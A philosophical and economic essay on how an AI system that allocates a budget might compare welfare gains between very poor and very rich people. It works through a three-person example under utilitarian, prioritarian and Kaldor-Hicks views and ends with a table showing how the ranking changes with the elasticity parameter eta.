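# Comparing welfare across very unequal people when setting AI objectives

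## The question, the terms and a worked case

An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a judgement that one person is better off than another, or that one person gains more than another from some change. Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Public officials make such comparisons, usually without numbers, whenever they fund a clinic in one district and leave a road unbuilt in another. Some economists make them with numbers. In weighted benefit-cost analysis, an analyst multiplies each person's gain in money by a weight before adding up the gains, so that a dollar to a poor household can count for more than a dollar to a rich one. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, notes that US federal guidance of 2023 supported this method, but that in 2025 the government went back to guidance from 2003, which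 does not support it.

An AI system that allocates a budget under the instruction to promote human wellbeing faces the same problem with less room for vagueness. If it ranks options by a score, the score implies a rate of exchange between one person's gain and another's, whether or not anybody chose that rate. Researchers already use language models for related tasks. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) applies them to the rules cities use to turn residents' preferences into a list of funded projects, and Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 of them allocate work among a group. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, finds much to recommend wellbeing as a goal for AI, partly because a system that pursued a person's real interests would not help that person to self-harm. But Gabriel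 also points out that the goal is incomplete until someone decides how to trade off the interests of different people.

### Three people, three options

Suppose the system can fund one of three projects that cost the same. The first would benefit only P, who is very poor, the second only M, who has a middle income by world standards, and the third only R, who is rich. The amounts are yearly consumption in dollars at purchasing power parity (PPP), a conversion rate between currencies that equalises what money buys.

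| Option | Who gains | Consumption now | Gain | Consumption after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | $1,000 | $400 | $1,400 | 40% |
| B | M | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | 50% |
| C | R | $100,000 | $80,000 | $180,000 | 80% |

P lives on about $2.70 a day, and R on a hundred times as much. The gains differ because the projects have different returns. For example, most of the money for P might be spent on reaching a remote village, while the money for R might secure a profitable contract. In dollars, R's gain is eight times M's and 200 times P's. R's gain is also the largest as a share of present consumption, which makes the case harder than the usual one, in which the same sum could go to a rich person or a poor one.

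To keep other questions out, the case assumes that the three are alike in age, health and family, that each would spend the whole gain within the year, and that none has earned the money or has a prior claim to it. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit likewise sets aside desert and entitlement to ask only which distribution is better. He grants that Robert Nozick would reject the question, because Nozick holds that most goods already belong to somebody and that nobody can say who should have them without knowing how they came about.

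### From money to value

A payment changes what a person can buy, the purchases change how well the person's life goes, and that change makes the overall outcome better or worse. Each step needs an assumption that the previous step does not supply.

The comparison first converts money into real consumption, meaning the goods and services a person actually gets. Putting P and R on one PPP scale assumes that a single set of prices can represent what both of them buy, even though they buy very different things. P's consumption also depends on how much of the money P keeps. If P's relatives take half of the $400, P's own consumption rises by $200.

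Inferring welfare from consumption first requires a view of what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it, and desire theorists to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Objective list theorists name goods, such as knowledge and friendship, whose value to a person isn't just pleasure or getting what they want. In all three families, money matters only as a means.

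The three accounts will often agree about P, because $400 of food and school fees brings relief, satisfies desires and improves health and education. They diverge where people have adapted to hardship. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's remark that someone who has had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone who grew up in comfort. If P has stopped wanting what P lacks, a system that counts satisfied desires will estimate a smaller gain from option A than one that counts nutrition and schooling.

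Most economists assume diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further dollar adds less welfare than the one before. "Utility" here is a number that represents a person's welfare, but economists also use the word for a number that records only the order of a person's preferences. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames this double meaning for a good deal of confusion and thinks philosophers should stop using the word. The order of a person's preferences doesn't determine how much more welfare one option gives than another. Suppose M always prefers more consumption to less, and let *c* be M's consumption. Then *c*, log *c* and *c*² all represent that preference, and they fit M's choices among sure amounts equally well. But they differ on how a rise from $30,000 to $40,000 compares with a rise from $20,000 to $30,000. The higher rise adds exactly as much when measured by *c*,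 less when measured by log *c* (0.29 against 0.41), and more when measured by *c*².

Hammitt concludes that diminishing marginal utility is partly a judgement, even for one person, and that this is less widely recognised than the difficulty of comparing two people. Surveys and behaviour can inform the judgement if an analyst assumes some link between them and welfare, but the choice of assumption makes a large difference. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* uses answers to hypothetical choices to estimate how sharply people's utility functions curve. The median estimate ranges from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on whether the questions concern risk, spending over time, altruism or inequality.

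Even if each person's curve were well founded, P's and R's curves would have no common unit. The usual shortcut is to give everyone the same curve. If people's curves differ, the analyst has to choose where to make them equal, and that choice can reverse the result even though nothing about either person has changed. Hammitt describes two methods. One sets everyone's welfare at 0 in some poor reference condition and at 1 in some good one. The person whose curve bends more then comes out better off at every point in between. The other makes the curves touch at a single point, such as the poverty line, and the same person then comes out worse off everywhere else.

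A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's welfare into one ranking of outcomes. If *u* is a person's welfare, the utilitarian function adds up everyone's *u*. The prioritarian function adds up *g*(*u*), where *g* rises with welfare but more and more slowly, so a gain counts for less the better off its recipient already is. Both assume welfarism, the view that only welfare has value, so they count rights, promises and the natural world only as far as these affect people's welfare.

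These functions require different information. We compare levels to find who is better off and units to find who gains more. We can be sure that P is worse off than R without knowing whether $400 would help P more than $80,000 would help R. The utilitarian sum requires only comparisons of units, so adding 100 to R's welfare number under every option doesn't change the ranking. The prioritarian sum also requires comparisons of levels, because how much R's gain counts depends on how well off R already is.

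An AI system adds one more step, because it is trained to maximise a reward function, which is a numerical score. How well that score reflects a social welfare function depends on the people who wrote it or the data that shaped it. Gabriel suspects that training by reward favours some moral views over others, because it resembles utilitarianism in structure, in that both select the action that yields the most of something. This is partly right, but a prioritarian sum is just as easy to maximise, so the method favours maximising in general and not counting everyone's gains equally in particular. Some rankings are harder to express as a score. The leximin rule compares outcomes by the worst-off person, then by the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on, and Broome points out that no value function can represent it.

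It is easy to lose track of which step a number belongs to. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the recipients were 12 smaller language models that stood in for people. The allocating model handed out questions and mathematics problems one at a time. Each task counted as a working opportunity, so more tasks meant more welfare. The score multiplied the evenness of the distribution by the number of correct answers per unit of cost. Most of the allocating models tended to favour the strongest performers. Shi and colleagues call this a utilitarian preference, but by their own definition of welfare it is a preference for output. A utilitarian would add up the tasks that the recipients received, and each task adds the same amount to that total whether a weak or a strong recipient gets it.

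### Two reasons for favouring the poor

Someone might want the money to go to P for either of two reasons. The first is that a dollar would improve P's life more than R's. The second is that a gain of a given size matters more when it goes to P, because P's life is going worse. Parfit distinguishes these by analogy. Resources have diminishing marginal utility, and on what he calls the Priority View, utility in turn "has diminishing marginal moral importance". A prioritarian can accept both reasons, while a utilitarian accepts only the first.

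In Hammitt's notation, the value of giving a person one more dollar is *g*′(*u*) × *u*′(*c*). Here *u*′(*c*) is the welfare the dollar adds, and *g*′(*u*) is the value of each unit of that welfare, including any priority weight. In an invented example, if a dollar adds five times as much welfare to P as to M, and a unit of welfare counts double when it goes to P, then a dollar to P counts ten times as much as a dollar to M.

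How much a dollar helps someone and how much priority weight that benefit gets can vary independently. Someone could be as badly off as P because of an illness that money hardly eases. A dollar would do little for this person, but any benefit it did bring would have a high priority weight. A student from a comfortable family who has run out of cash before the end of the month would benefit a great deal from $50, but that benefit would have a lower priority weight because the student's life is going well.

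Parfit's test case comes from Thomas Nagel, who imagines a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city with special treatment for the second child or to a suburb where the first would flourish. Parfit puts the children's welfare at 20 and 10 in the city and at 25 and 9 in the suburb, though he warns that such figures look more precise than welfare can be. These are units of welfare, so they already account for the diminishing value of money, and the suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30. A parent who still thinks the city better must be giving extra weight to the child who is worse off or must care about equality for its own sake. A little extra weight is not enough to favour the city. If *g* is the square root, a formula that Broome uses as an example of prioritarianism, the suburb still has the higher total, 8.00 against 7.63. Reversing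 the order requires a more sharply curved function, and −1/*u* only just does so (−0.150 for the city against −0.151 for the suburb).

The two reasons are also open to different kinds of challenge. The claim that money does more for the poor is an empirical generalisation, and Parfit notes that it has exceptions. The priority claim is moral, so no finding about incomes could refute it. Hammitt argues that the estimate of *u*′ also rests on judgements that no data can confirm. He therefore rejects a division of labour in which a designer would estimate *u*′ from data and leave *g* to ethics, which is roughly the view he attributes to the economists Acland and Greenberg.

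People do not distinguish the reasons in their intuitive judgments either. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, asked subjects to judge distributions of money or of life expectancy, and found them less sensitive to differences at the high end. The subjects also rated the utility of each outcome. When they then judged distributions described in terms of those ratings, they again gave less weight to the high end, by a similar amount, although the ratings already accounted for declining marginal utility. Greene and Baron think people take a sensible rule about goods and wrongly apply it to utility itself. A prioritarian could reply that the subjects were expressing a moral view. One of the experiments counts against that reply, because subjects were also averse to risk when the stakes of a gamble were in units of utility, and priority between people cannot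 explain that aversion. This does not prove that the subjects were mistaken, because their aversion would be reasonable if risk to a person's welfare is bad in itself, which Broome thinks quite plausible.

A designer who bases an AI system's objective on public opinion risks counting the same concern twice. *Who Should Get Money?* elicits welfare weights from samples of the American population, and defines them as the value that citizens assign to a $1 gain in consumption for a given person. Each weight is already the product of the money's marginal utility and any priority for the badly off. A designer who read the tenfold figure for P as marginal utility alone, and then doubled it for priority, would value P's dollar at twenty times M's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which estimates a reward function from people's choices between outputs, would likewise capture the product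 without separating the two factors.

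## The case against comparing welfare between people

People refuse to weigh P's gain against R's for different reasons. Some economists have held that no evidence could support the comparison. Others recommend adding up gains and losses in money and leaving distribution to the tax system. Some AI researchers argue that a system should follow the norms of its role and the decisions of a legitimate public process rather than maximise a total. Rejecting one of these views doesn't require rejecting the others. Someone who finds it obvious that P is worse off than R can still think that a machine shouldn't act on that judgement.

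### Robbins and the missing test

In the early 1930s most English economists accepted an argument for redistribution based on diminishing marginal utility. They reasoned that an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, so moving it from rich to poor raises total utility, provided production doesn't fall. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the London economist Lionel Robbins (1932) objected that diminishing marginal utility describes how a single person ranks the uses of a good, and doesn't show that two people's rankings reflect magnitudes anyone could compare.

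Robbins argued that if we disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another at given prices, we can ask A or watch what A does. But asking doesn't help if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because each may claim to get more and neither can look into the other's mind. Testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins then imagined a man from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Robbins thought we could not refute him, though we might be indignant.

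Robbins thought comparing welfare between people was "essentially normative", but he did not rule it out. He was content for democracies to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, so long as nobody presented the assumption as a scientific finding. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, points out that Robbins wanted economists to think long and widely about ethics, and denied only that they could settle ethical questions as scientists. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), a comment that first appeared in 1938, Robbins called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". They are slender for an AI designer too, because an objective is already a choice of values. A designer can agree with Robbins and still give P's gain extra weight, but can't describe that weight as a measurement.

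A. C. Pigou, who had founded the field that Robbins's argument threatened, put the burden of proof on Robbins's side. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, Pigou (1951) observed that nobody can prove that other people exist, yet everybody is sure that they do. He argued that because people are much alike in the respects we can test, we may infer that they are probably alike in their capacity for satisfaction, unless we have a special reason to think otherwise. He applied this inference only to typical members of groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and Leeds, not to arbitrary pairs of individuals.

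This seems to me a fair answer to the man from the higher caste, who gives no reason for the tenfold difference he claims. It helps less with P as an individual, although a system that allocates money across thousands of villages would mostly deal with averages. Pigou also conceded that, while we can rank satisfactions and the differences between them, we cannot put them on a numerical scale. On that view, a designer might learn from observation that P gains more than R from some change, but not that P gains five times as much.

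### What people's choices leave open

Robbins's point can be stated precisely. Suppose R's utility is 44 if R loses an existing contract, 50 if nothing changes, and 53 under option C. If R maximises expected utility, R will risk the existing contract for the new one only when the chance of success is above two-thirds. Multiplying all three numbers by ten, or adding a constant to them, changes neither this threshold nor R's choice in any other gamble.

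The sum across people does change. Suppose P's utility is 10 now and 14 under option A. Before the rescaling, A adds 4 to the total and C adds 3. After it, C adds 30. We could never tell from R's choices which set of numbers to compare with P's. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* states the general point that choice behaviour doesn't determine how the strengths of different people's preferences compare. Economists who take the ordinal view go further and use utility to record only the order of a person's preferences.

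Kenneth Arrow, who shared the ordinal view, asked what social rankings are possible under it. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent ranking for society. Such a rule must put one option above another if everyone does, and it must rank any two options solely by how people rank those two, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

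Two people are enough to show how the problem arises, though the proof for larger groups takes more steps. Suppose P prefers A to C, R prefers C to A, and the rule ranks A above C. By independence, it must do so whenever P prefers A and R prefers C, whether R stands to lose a cup of coffee or a house. Now let P rank the options A, C, B and let R rank them C, B, A. The rule puts A above C, and it puts C above B because both people do. For consistency it must put A above B, and by independence it must do so whenever P prefers A and R prefers B. Repeating the step with other rankings shows that P's preference decides every pair, which makes P a dictator. If the rule had ranked C above A at the start, R would be the dictator, and if it had declared a tie, similar steps would lead to a contradiction.

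Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, conclude from Arrow's result that we generally cannot give an AI system a complete set of social preferences. That follows for rules that use only people's rankings. The rule in the example ends up with a dictator because it cannot use the difference in stakes between the coffee and the house. A rule that also uses information about how much each person gains can add up the gains, and one that uses information about who is worst off can apply leximin. Neither needs a dictator, so the theorem can equally be read as a reason to allow comparisons.

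The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the problem lies in the theory that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. If preferences only rank outcomes, we can compare two people when one is at the top or bottom of their own ranking, but not when both are in the middle. If preferences also have strengths within a bounded range, Hausman thinks the only way to compare them is to give everyone 0 for the worst outcome in their ranking and 1 for the best. Suppose P has never imagined anything better than a tin roof and a full granary, while R dreams of a private island. P could easily come out as better off, which seems strange. Hausman takes this as a reason to reject the preference theory, because morality requires comparisons and the theory can't provide acceptable ones.

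Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman hasn't shown the zero-one rule to be the only option. She adds that requiring a tenable theory of welfare to yield ethically acceptable comparisons could rule out other plausible theories too. Even if both replies are correct, neither shows that P and R are incomparable.

### Preferring to be someone else

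John Harsanyi tried to base comparisons of welfare between people on preferences by widening what those preferences are about. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain the idea with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Each may also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. This extended preference ranks one person's situation against another's, so it has the right form for comparing levels of welfare. Preferences among lotteries over such situations would also allow comparisons of units of welfare.

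Harsanyi thought that everyone's extended preferences would agree, so we wouldn't have to choose whose should count. People's preferences differ because different causes have shaped them, and if we include all those causes in the descriptions of the lives to be ranked, nothing seems to remain that could make two people rank them differently. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome 1993) shows that this argument confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Thinking about a cause of our preferences doesn't remove its influence on them. For example, Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's character, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's character, and he expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. He recognises that he would care less about knowledge as a financial adviser, but he still prefers the academic's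 life because he cares about knowledge now.

A formula that predicts P's preferences from P's circumstances and R's from R's doesn't tell us which of them is better off. The same problem arises when we compare one person at different ages. Suppose *t*/100 × log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) × log *e* represents your preferences between comfort *c* and excitement *e* at age *t*. If *c* and *e* stay fixed and *c* is larger, this number rises as you get older. If we divide the formula by *t*/100, it still represents the same preferences at every age, but the number now falls as you get older (as long as *e* is above 1). Both versions fit your preferences equally well, so they can't tell us whether you are better off when you are old.

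Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, accepts that people's extended preferences differ, but bases these preferences on a spectator's concern for another person. Harsanyi had asked the spectator to imagine being that person. Adler objects that the person may have attributes the spectator could not acquire without becoming someone else. On his account, interpersonal comparisons come from many sympathetic spectators, who may disagree.

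Using people's extended preferences, or rankings of lives, to compare welfare requires a way to combine them. In earlier work, Adler proposed counting one life as better than another only when all the extended preferences agree. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, argue that this leaves a vast number of lives incomparable, because rational people can differ so widely. They also show that rules that leave fewer lives incomparable face an impossibility result similar to Arrow's theorem, since combining rankings of lives is much like combining rankings of options. They recommend dropping Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

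Greaves and Lederman have a more basic objection to the whole approach. Suppose P would rather stay in the village, but most spectators, considering P's life with P's tastes, prefer that P move to the city. If the majority's preference decides which life is better for P, P's welfare no longer follows P's preferences about P's own life, and that link was the appeal of the preference theory. If only unanimous judgements count, comparisons become rare. Greaves and Lederman see one remaining option, but it makes the link between preference and welfare holistic in a way they find deeply unattractive.

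None of these critics doubts that comparisons are possible. Greaves and Lederman take it as given that a child who gets a mosquito net gains far more than the donor loses by giving up $5. Broome is sure that we can compare people's wellbeing and concludes that the comparison must rest on something other than preferences. I think we should be more confident in the judgement about the net than in any of the theories that have failed to explain it.

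### Rough comparisons

Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Anyone who is willing to answer has made an interpersonal comparison, but not a precise one. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes how Sen turned this into a method. Let *w*ᵢ be the rate at which person *i*'s utility converts into a common unit. We don't know the exact rates, but we can rule some out. Option *x* then counts as better than option *y* only if

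Σ *w*ᵢ × [*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*)] > 0

for every set of rates that we have not ruled out. If we rule out nothing, we can say little more than that an option is better when someone gains and nobody loses. If we rule out all but one set of rates, we get a complete utilitarian ranking. Anything in between gives a partial ranking.

Pivato thinks that rough comparisons of this sort are enough for many public decisions, including whether to transfer wealth from the very rich to the very poor. Suppose, for illustration, that each person's utility is the logarithm of their consumption multiplied by an unknown conversion rate, which may differ between people. An extra $400 raises the logarithm by 0.336 for P and 0.004 for R. P's increase is 84 times as large, so giving P the $400 adds more welfare unless R's conversion rate is more than 84 times P's. The factor of ten claimed by the man in Robbins's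 example would be too small to change this result.

The three options in the worked case are harder to rank, because R stands to get $80,000. On the same assumption, R gains 0.588 units, and A beats C only if P's units count for at least 1.75 times as much as R's. If we are unsure of the relative rate by a factor of two in either direction, we can't rank A and C. So whether a rough comparison is enough depends on how much each person stands to gain and how quickly money loses its value as people get richer, as well as on how unequal they are.

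Pivato gives another argument that such comparisons are possible. We compare our present selves with past and future ones whenever we save money, take up a course of study or enter therapy, and these can change our tastes and character considerably. If you can judge that you enjoy the piano more than you did as a teenager, you have in effect compared two different minds. The analogy is limited, since you remember being the teenager and R doesn't remember being P. But it makes it hard to maintain that any difference in psychology rules out comparison.

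### Counting dollars

An analyst who wants to avoid comparing welfare between people can ask what they would pay instead. According to Scarantino, Robbins's *Essay* first had a tangible effect on economic practice in 1939, when Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks launched the New Welfare Economics. Both had belonged to Robbins's circle at the London School of Economics. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. In practice, analysts usually apply the test by adding up what the winners would pay for a change and subtracting what the losers would need in compensation.

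Option C is the best of the three projects under this test. Each person would pay up to the whole of their gain, so P would bid $400, M $10,000 and R $80,000. R could give P $400 and M $10,000 and keep $69,600, which would leave everyone at least as well off as under A or B. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't require indifference to P. A government that always chose the most valuable projects and redistributed the proceeds could, in principle, leave everybody better off than one that chose projects for their effects on distribution.

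However, somebody has to make the payments. If P and R live in different countries, there may be no tax authority that covers both. Getting $400 of consumption to P may also cost far more than $400 if P's village is remote. If R had to finance projects like A and B in full, the $80,000 would cover both only if each cost $40,000 or less. And if no transfer is made, P still lives on $1,000 a year.

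Without the transfers, choosing C by this test requires comparing the welfare of P and R. Greaves and Lederman remark that the test in effect makes this comparison implicitly, by treating a marginal dollar as worth the same amount of wellbeing to everyone, however rich they are. Korinek and Balwit reach the same point starting from utilitarianism. If a utilitarian assumes that each person's utility rises linearly with consumption, then maximising welfare is the same as maximising total consumption, regardless of who gets it. In the notation of the previous section, *g*′(*u*) × *u*′(*c*) equals 1 for P, M and R alike.

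That assumption is implausible even for one person. Pigou pointed out that nobody supposes a person with £1,000 a year gets only a thousand times as much satisfaction from the whole income as from the last pound of it. Money works as a measure for small changes in one person's spending, and R's $80,000 is not a small change. How much people would pay also depends on how much they have. P could offer at most a few hundred dollars for a medicine that would save P's life, which is less than R might pay for a better seat on a plane.

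A defender can reply that the test measures efficiency and was never meant to measure welfare. That position is coherent, but it means the test doesn't determine which project to fund, and a system that always funds the winner is using the test for something other than measuring efficiency. Robbins would not have approved of that use. He applied the same objections to arguments from market outcomes as to arguments for redistribution, and wrote that there is "no penumbra of approbation round the theory of equilibrium".

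### Following a role

Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effects on others, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking account of everyone it affects. An assistant that R uses to win the contract is directly aligned if it secures option C, even if it has no information about P. Comparing P and R becomes important when the aim is social alignment, or when the operator is something like an aid agency, whose goals concern other people.

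Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a system that serves many people should not try to satisfy their aggregate preferences. They think it should instead follow norms that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in it has helped to negotiate. A good assistant, for example, serves its user within limits that protect other people. When options are hard to compare, it helps the user make an informed decision rather than pretending to know which is best.

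Part of their case is the familiar doubt about comparability. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem supports ranking outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities, but utility theory provides no way to compare one person's utility with another's. The rest of their case is practical and political. Inferring everyone's preferences and planning for all of them would be computationally intractable for a single system. No developer has an incentive to build an impartially benevolent system, and whoever controlled it would have immense power, so we would probably get a tyranny of its creators' values. Korinek and Balwit similarly worry that a perfect altruist running an AI system on society's behalf would become a dictator if the altruist misread what society wanted and no democratic process could correct the mistake.

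I find the political argument strong, and it doesn't depend on scepticism about welfare. Suppose a system correctly works out that option A is best, but the council that controls the budget has voted for B. Being right would not entitle the system to move the money. But the council members had to vote on some basis, and how much P, M and R would gain is an obvious consideration.

Role norms work well for assistants but less well for systems that allocate money. A funding agency might instruct its system to serve the poorest first, which selects A, to seek the highest return, which selects C, or to draw lots. Choosing "poorest first" already involves comparing P with R, and choosing a lottery means deciding that the differences between them shouldn't matter. The people who set the system's norms therefore make the comparison themselves, which is an improvement over leaving it to the system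 if they are accountable to P as well as to R.

It is also doubtful that negotiation can avoid comparisons. P has little to bargain with and may be left out of the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this kind of problem and suggest that fair agreement may require standards that nobody could reasonably reject. But to decide whether P could reasonably reject option C, we have to compare what P loses under C with what R loses under A. They make such a comparison themselves when they say that one person's severe illness should count for more than the inconvenience to another of wearing a mask to prevent it. They claim that a comparison like this needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide, which is close to Robbins's view.

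One could compare resources instead of welfare, as John Rawls did with primary goods. This is fairly easy when people differ only in income. When they also differ in health and freedom, someone has to combine all three into an index, and Pivato, following Arrow, notes that this raises much the same difficulties as comparing welfare.

When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system follow the norms people would hypothetically agree on, or that each party run its own system if the effects on others are small. Separate systems would not help here, because P, M and R are competing for one budget. Korinek and Balwit suggest that a system act on the rankings that nearly everyone in a society accepts and never contradict them. Like Sen's method, this yields only a partial ranking. Most people would probably agree that an equal sum should go to P before R, but they are much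 less likely to agree on A over C as the options stand. A system built on this principle could follow the agreed ranking and refer the choice between A and C to the people responsible for the budget. They would also have to tell it what to do if the money is about to lapse and they haven't decided, because P, M and R all get nothing if it lapses.

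## The utilitarian view that equal welfare gains count equally

The officials choosing between A and C could take the utilitarian view and fund the project that adds most to total welfare. P would then have the stronger claim only if the money would do more for P. Classical utilitarians also held that welfare is pleasure and that we ought always to bring about the best outcome, but a designer can accept adding up welfare without accepting either claim.

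### Why add?

The first argument for the view is impartiality. John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham with the maxim that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one, and an official who favoured R's gain because R was a friend would violate it. But impartiality doesn't imply that welfare should be summed, because it requires only that the outcome would be neither better nor worse if P and R swapped lives. Leximin meets that requirement, and so does a rule that adds up the square roots of people's welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify summing in particular, and little more in Mill.

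From the 1950s Harsanyi offered two arguments to fill the gap. In one, an observer ranks outcomes without knowing who they will be. In the worked case, they have a one-in-three chance of being each of P, M and R. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose the option with the highest average welfare, which for three people is also the one with the highest total. John Rawls later used a similar veil of ignorance but concluded that people behind it would choose the option in which the worst-off person does best. P is the worst off under every option, so they would choose A. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about how to choose under uncertainty, and Harsanyi's approach, maximising expected utility, is the standard theory.

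Harsanyi's other argument, the aggregation theorem, needs no veil. It ranks prospects, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, and has three premises:

- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys expected utility theory. Roughly, it is consistent and weighs each possible outcome by its probability.
- The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person does the same.
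- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

These premises imply that we can represent overall goodness as the sum of one number for each person. These numbers are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, chosen so that the value of a gamble to a person is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. R's 44, 50 and 53 in the previous section were numbers of this kind.

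The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which implies that overall goodness depends only on each person's expected utility. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values in the two. Because the overall ranking also follows expected utility theory, overall goodness is halfway between its two values as well. Any function of people's expected utilities that always has this property is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

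The theorem excludes, for example, a rule that adds the square roots of P's and R's utilities. Suppose one option is a fair coin toss that gives one of them 100 and the other 0, and the other option gives each of them 49 for certain. The toss scores 10 however it lands, and the certain option scores 14, so the rule ranks the certain option higher. But each person's expected utility from the toss is 50, so the certain option is worse for both.

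An egalitarian can accept that. The toss is certain to leave somebody at 0, and if equality matters in itself, avoiding that outcome may justify giving up one unit of each person's expected utility. Greaves recognises this as a principled reason for rejecting the Pareto premise. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to a different premise, that the overall ranking must obey expected utility theory. Under that theory, if one dose of medicine could save either of two patients, tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as giving it to one of them, but many people think the toss is fairer. A utilitarian can reply that any unfairness is part of the outcome, but must then say whose welfare it reduces.

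Because these utilities have no common unit, the theorem also does not fix the weights, so one unit of R's welfare could count as much as five of P's. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi's premises support adding up people's welfare, but the equal weights have to come from impartiality, together with some way of comparing gains between people.

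### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised another objection. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent how a person's prospects rank when there is risk. They must put sure outcomes in the same order as welfare does, but they needn't match welfare on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, because it is prudent to give up some average welfare for safety. Harsanyi's sum then adds up square roots of welfare. Broome uses that formula to illustrate prioritarianism, so the theorem would have proved a rival to utilitarianism.

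Harsanyi never quite answered this. He replied that anyone who chose policies by maximising a sum of these utilities but refused to call them welfare would be a utilitarian in camouflage. Sen was content to say that his welfare numbers reflected his own introspection. Greaves thinks Harsanyi may have wanted every quantity to have a measurement procedure, whereas Sen thought intuition was enough. She rejects both positions.

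Her own defence of Harsanyi is that the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup", because there was no definite quantity for him to have missed. The way early utilitarians talked about welfare settled which lives were better, but it didn't fully settle which numerical scale they meant. Harsanyi picked a scale that made utilitarianism precise and then asked whether it was true.

The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes "equal gains count equally" less of a discovery than it sounded, because if the scale is partly a matter of choice, so is which gains are equal. It also limits how designers can use Harsanyi's theorem. His premises support adding up numbers whose expected values rank risky options correctly for each person. A designer who adds up life satisfaction scores as estimates of welfare can't cite the theorem without first showing that the scores meet this condition.

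Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, argues that "total welfare" can be a true sum only if welfare has a natural zero, and that every way of finding one brings controversial commitments about the good. Two rooms at 2°C, for example, do not have a combined temperature of 4°C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. We don't need a zero in the worked case, because the same people exist under every option and only their gains matter.

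### How the verdict depends on η

To get from dollars to welfare, economists usually give everyone the same curve:

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), or u(c) = ln c when η = 1

Here *c* is yearly consumption, and η (eta) is the income elasticity of marginal utility. The slope of the curve, c^(−η), is the value of an extra dollar, which falls by about η% for each 1% rise in consumption. A dollar to P therefore adds (c_R/c_P)^η times as much welfare as a dollar to R. Since R consumes 100 times as much as P, that multiple is 100 at η = 1, 1,000 at η = 1.5 and 10,000 at η = 2.

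At η = 1, the gains are 0.588 from C, 0.405 from B and 0.336 from A, so a utilitarian funds C, the rich person's project. The table gives the results for other values of η. It shows each gain as a multiple of the gain from A, because changing η also changes the unit of welfare.

| η | Value of a dollar to P, relative to R | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
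| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 200 | C, B, A |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.75 | C, B, A |
| 1.3 | 398 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | A, B, C |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.016 | A, B, C |

The ranking reverses completely within a narrow range of η. A overtakes B at about 1.06 and C at about 1.12, and B overtakes C at about 1.22. Two utilitarians who agree on every moral question could therefore fund different projects because one thinks η is 1 and the other thinks it is 1.5.

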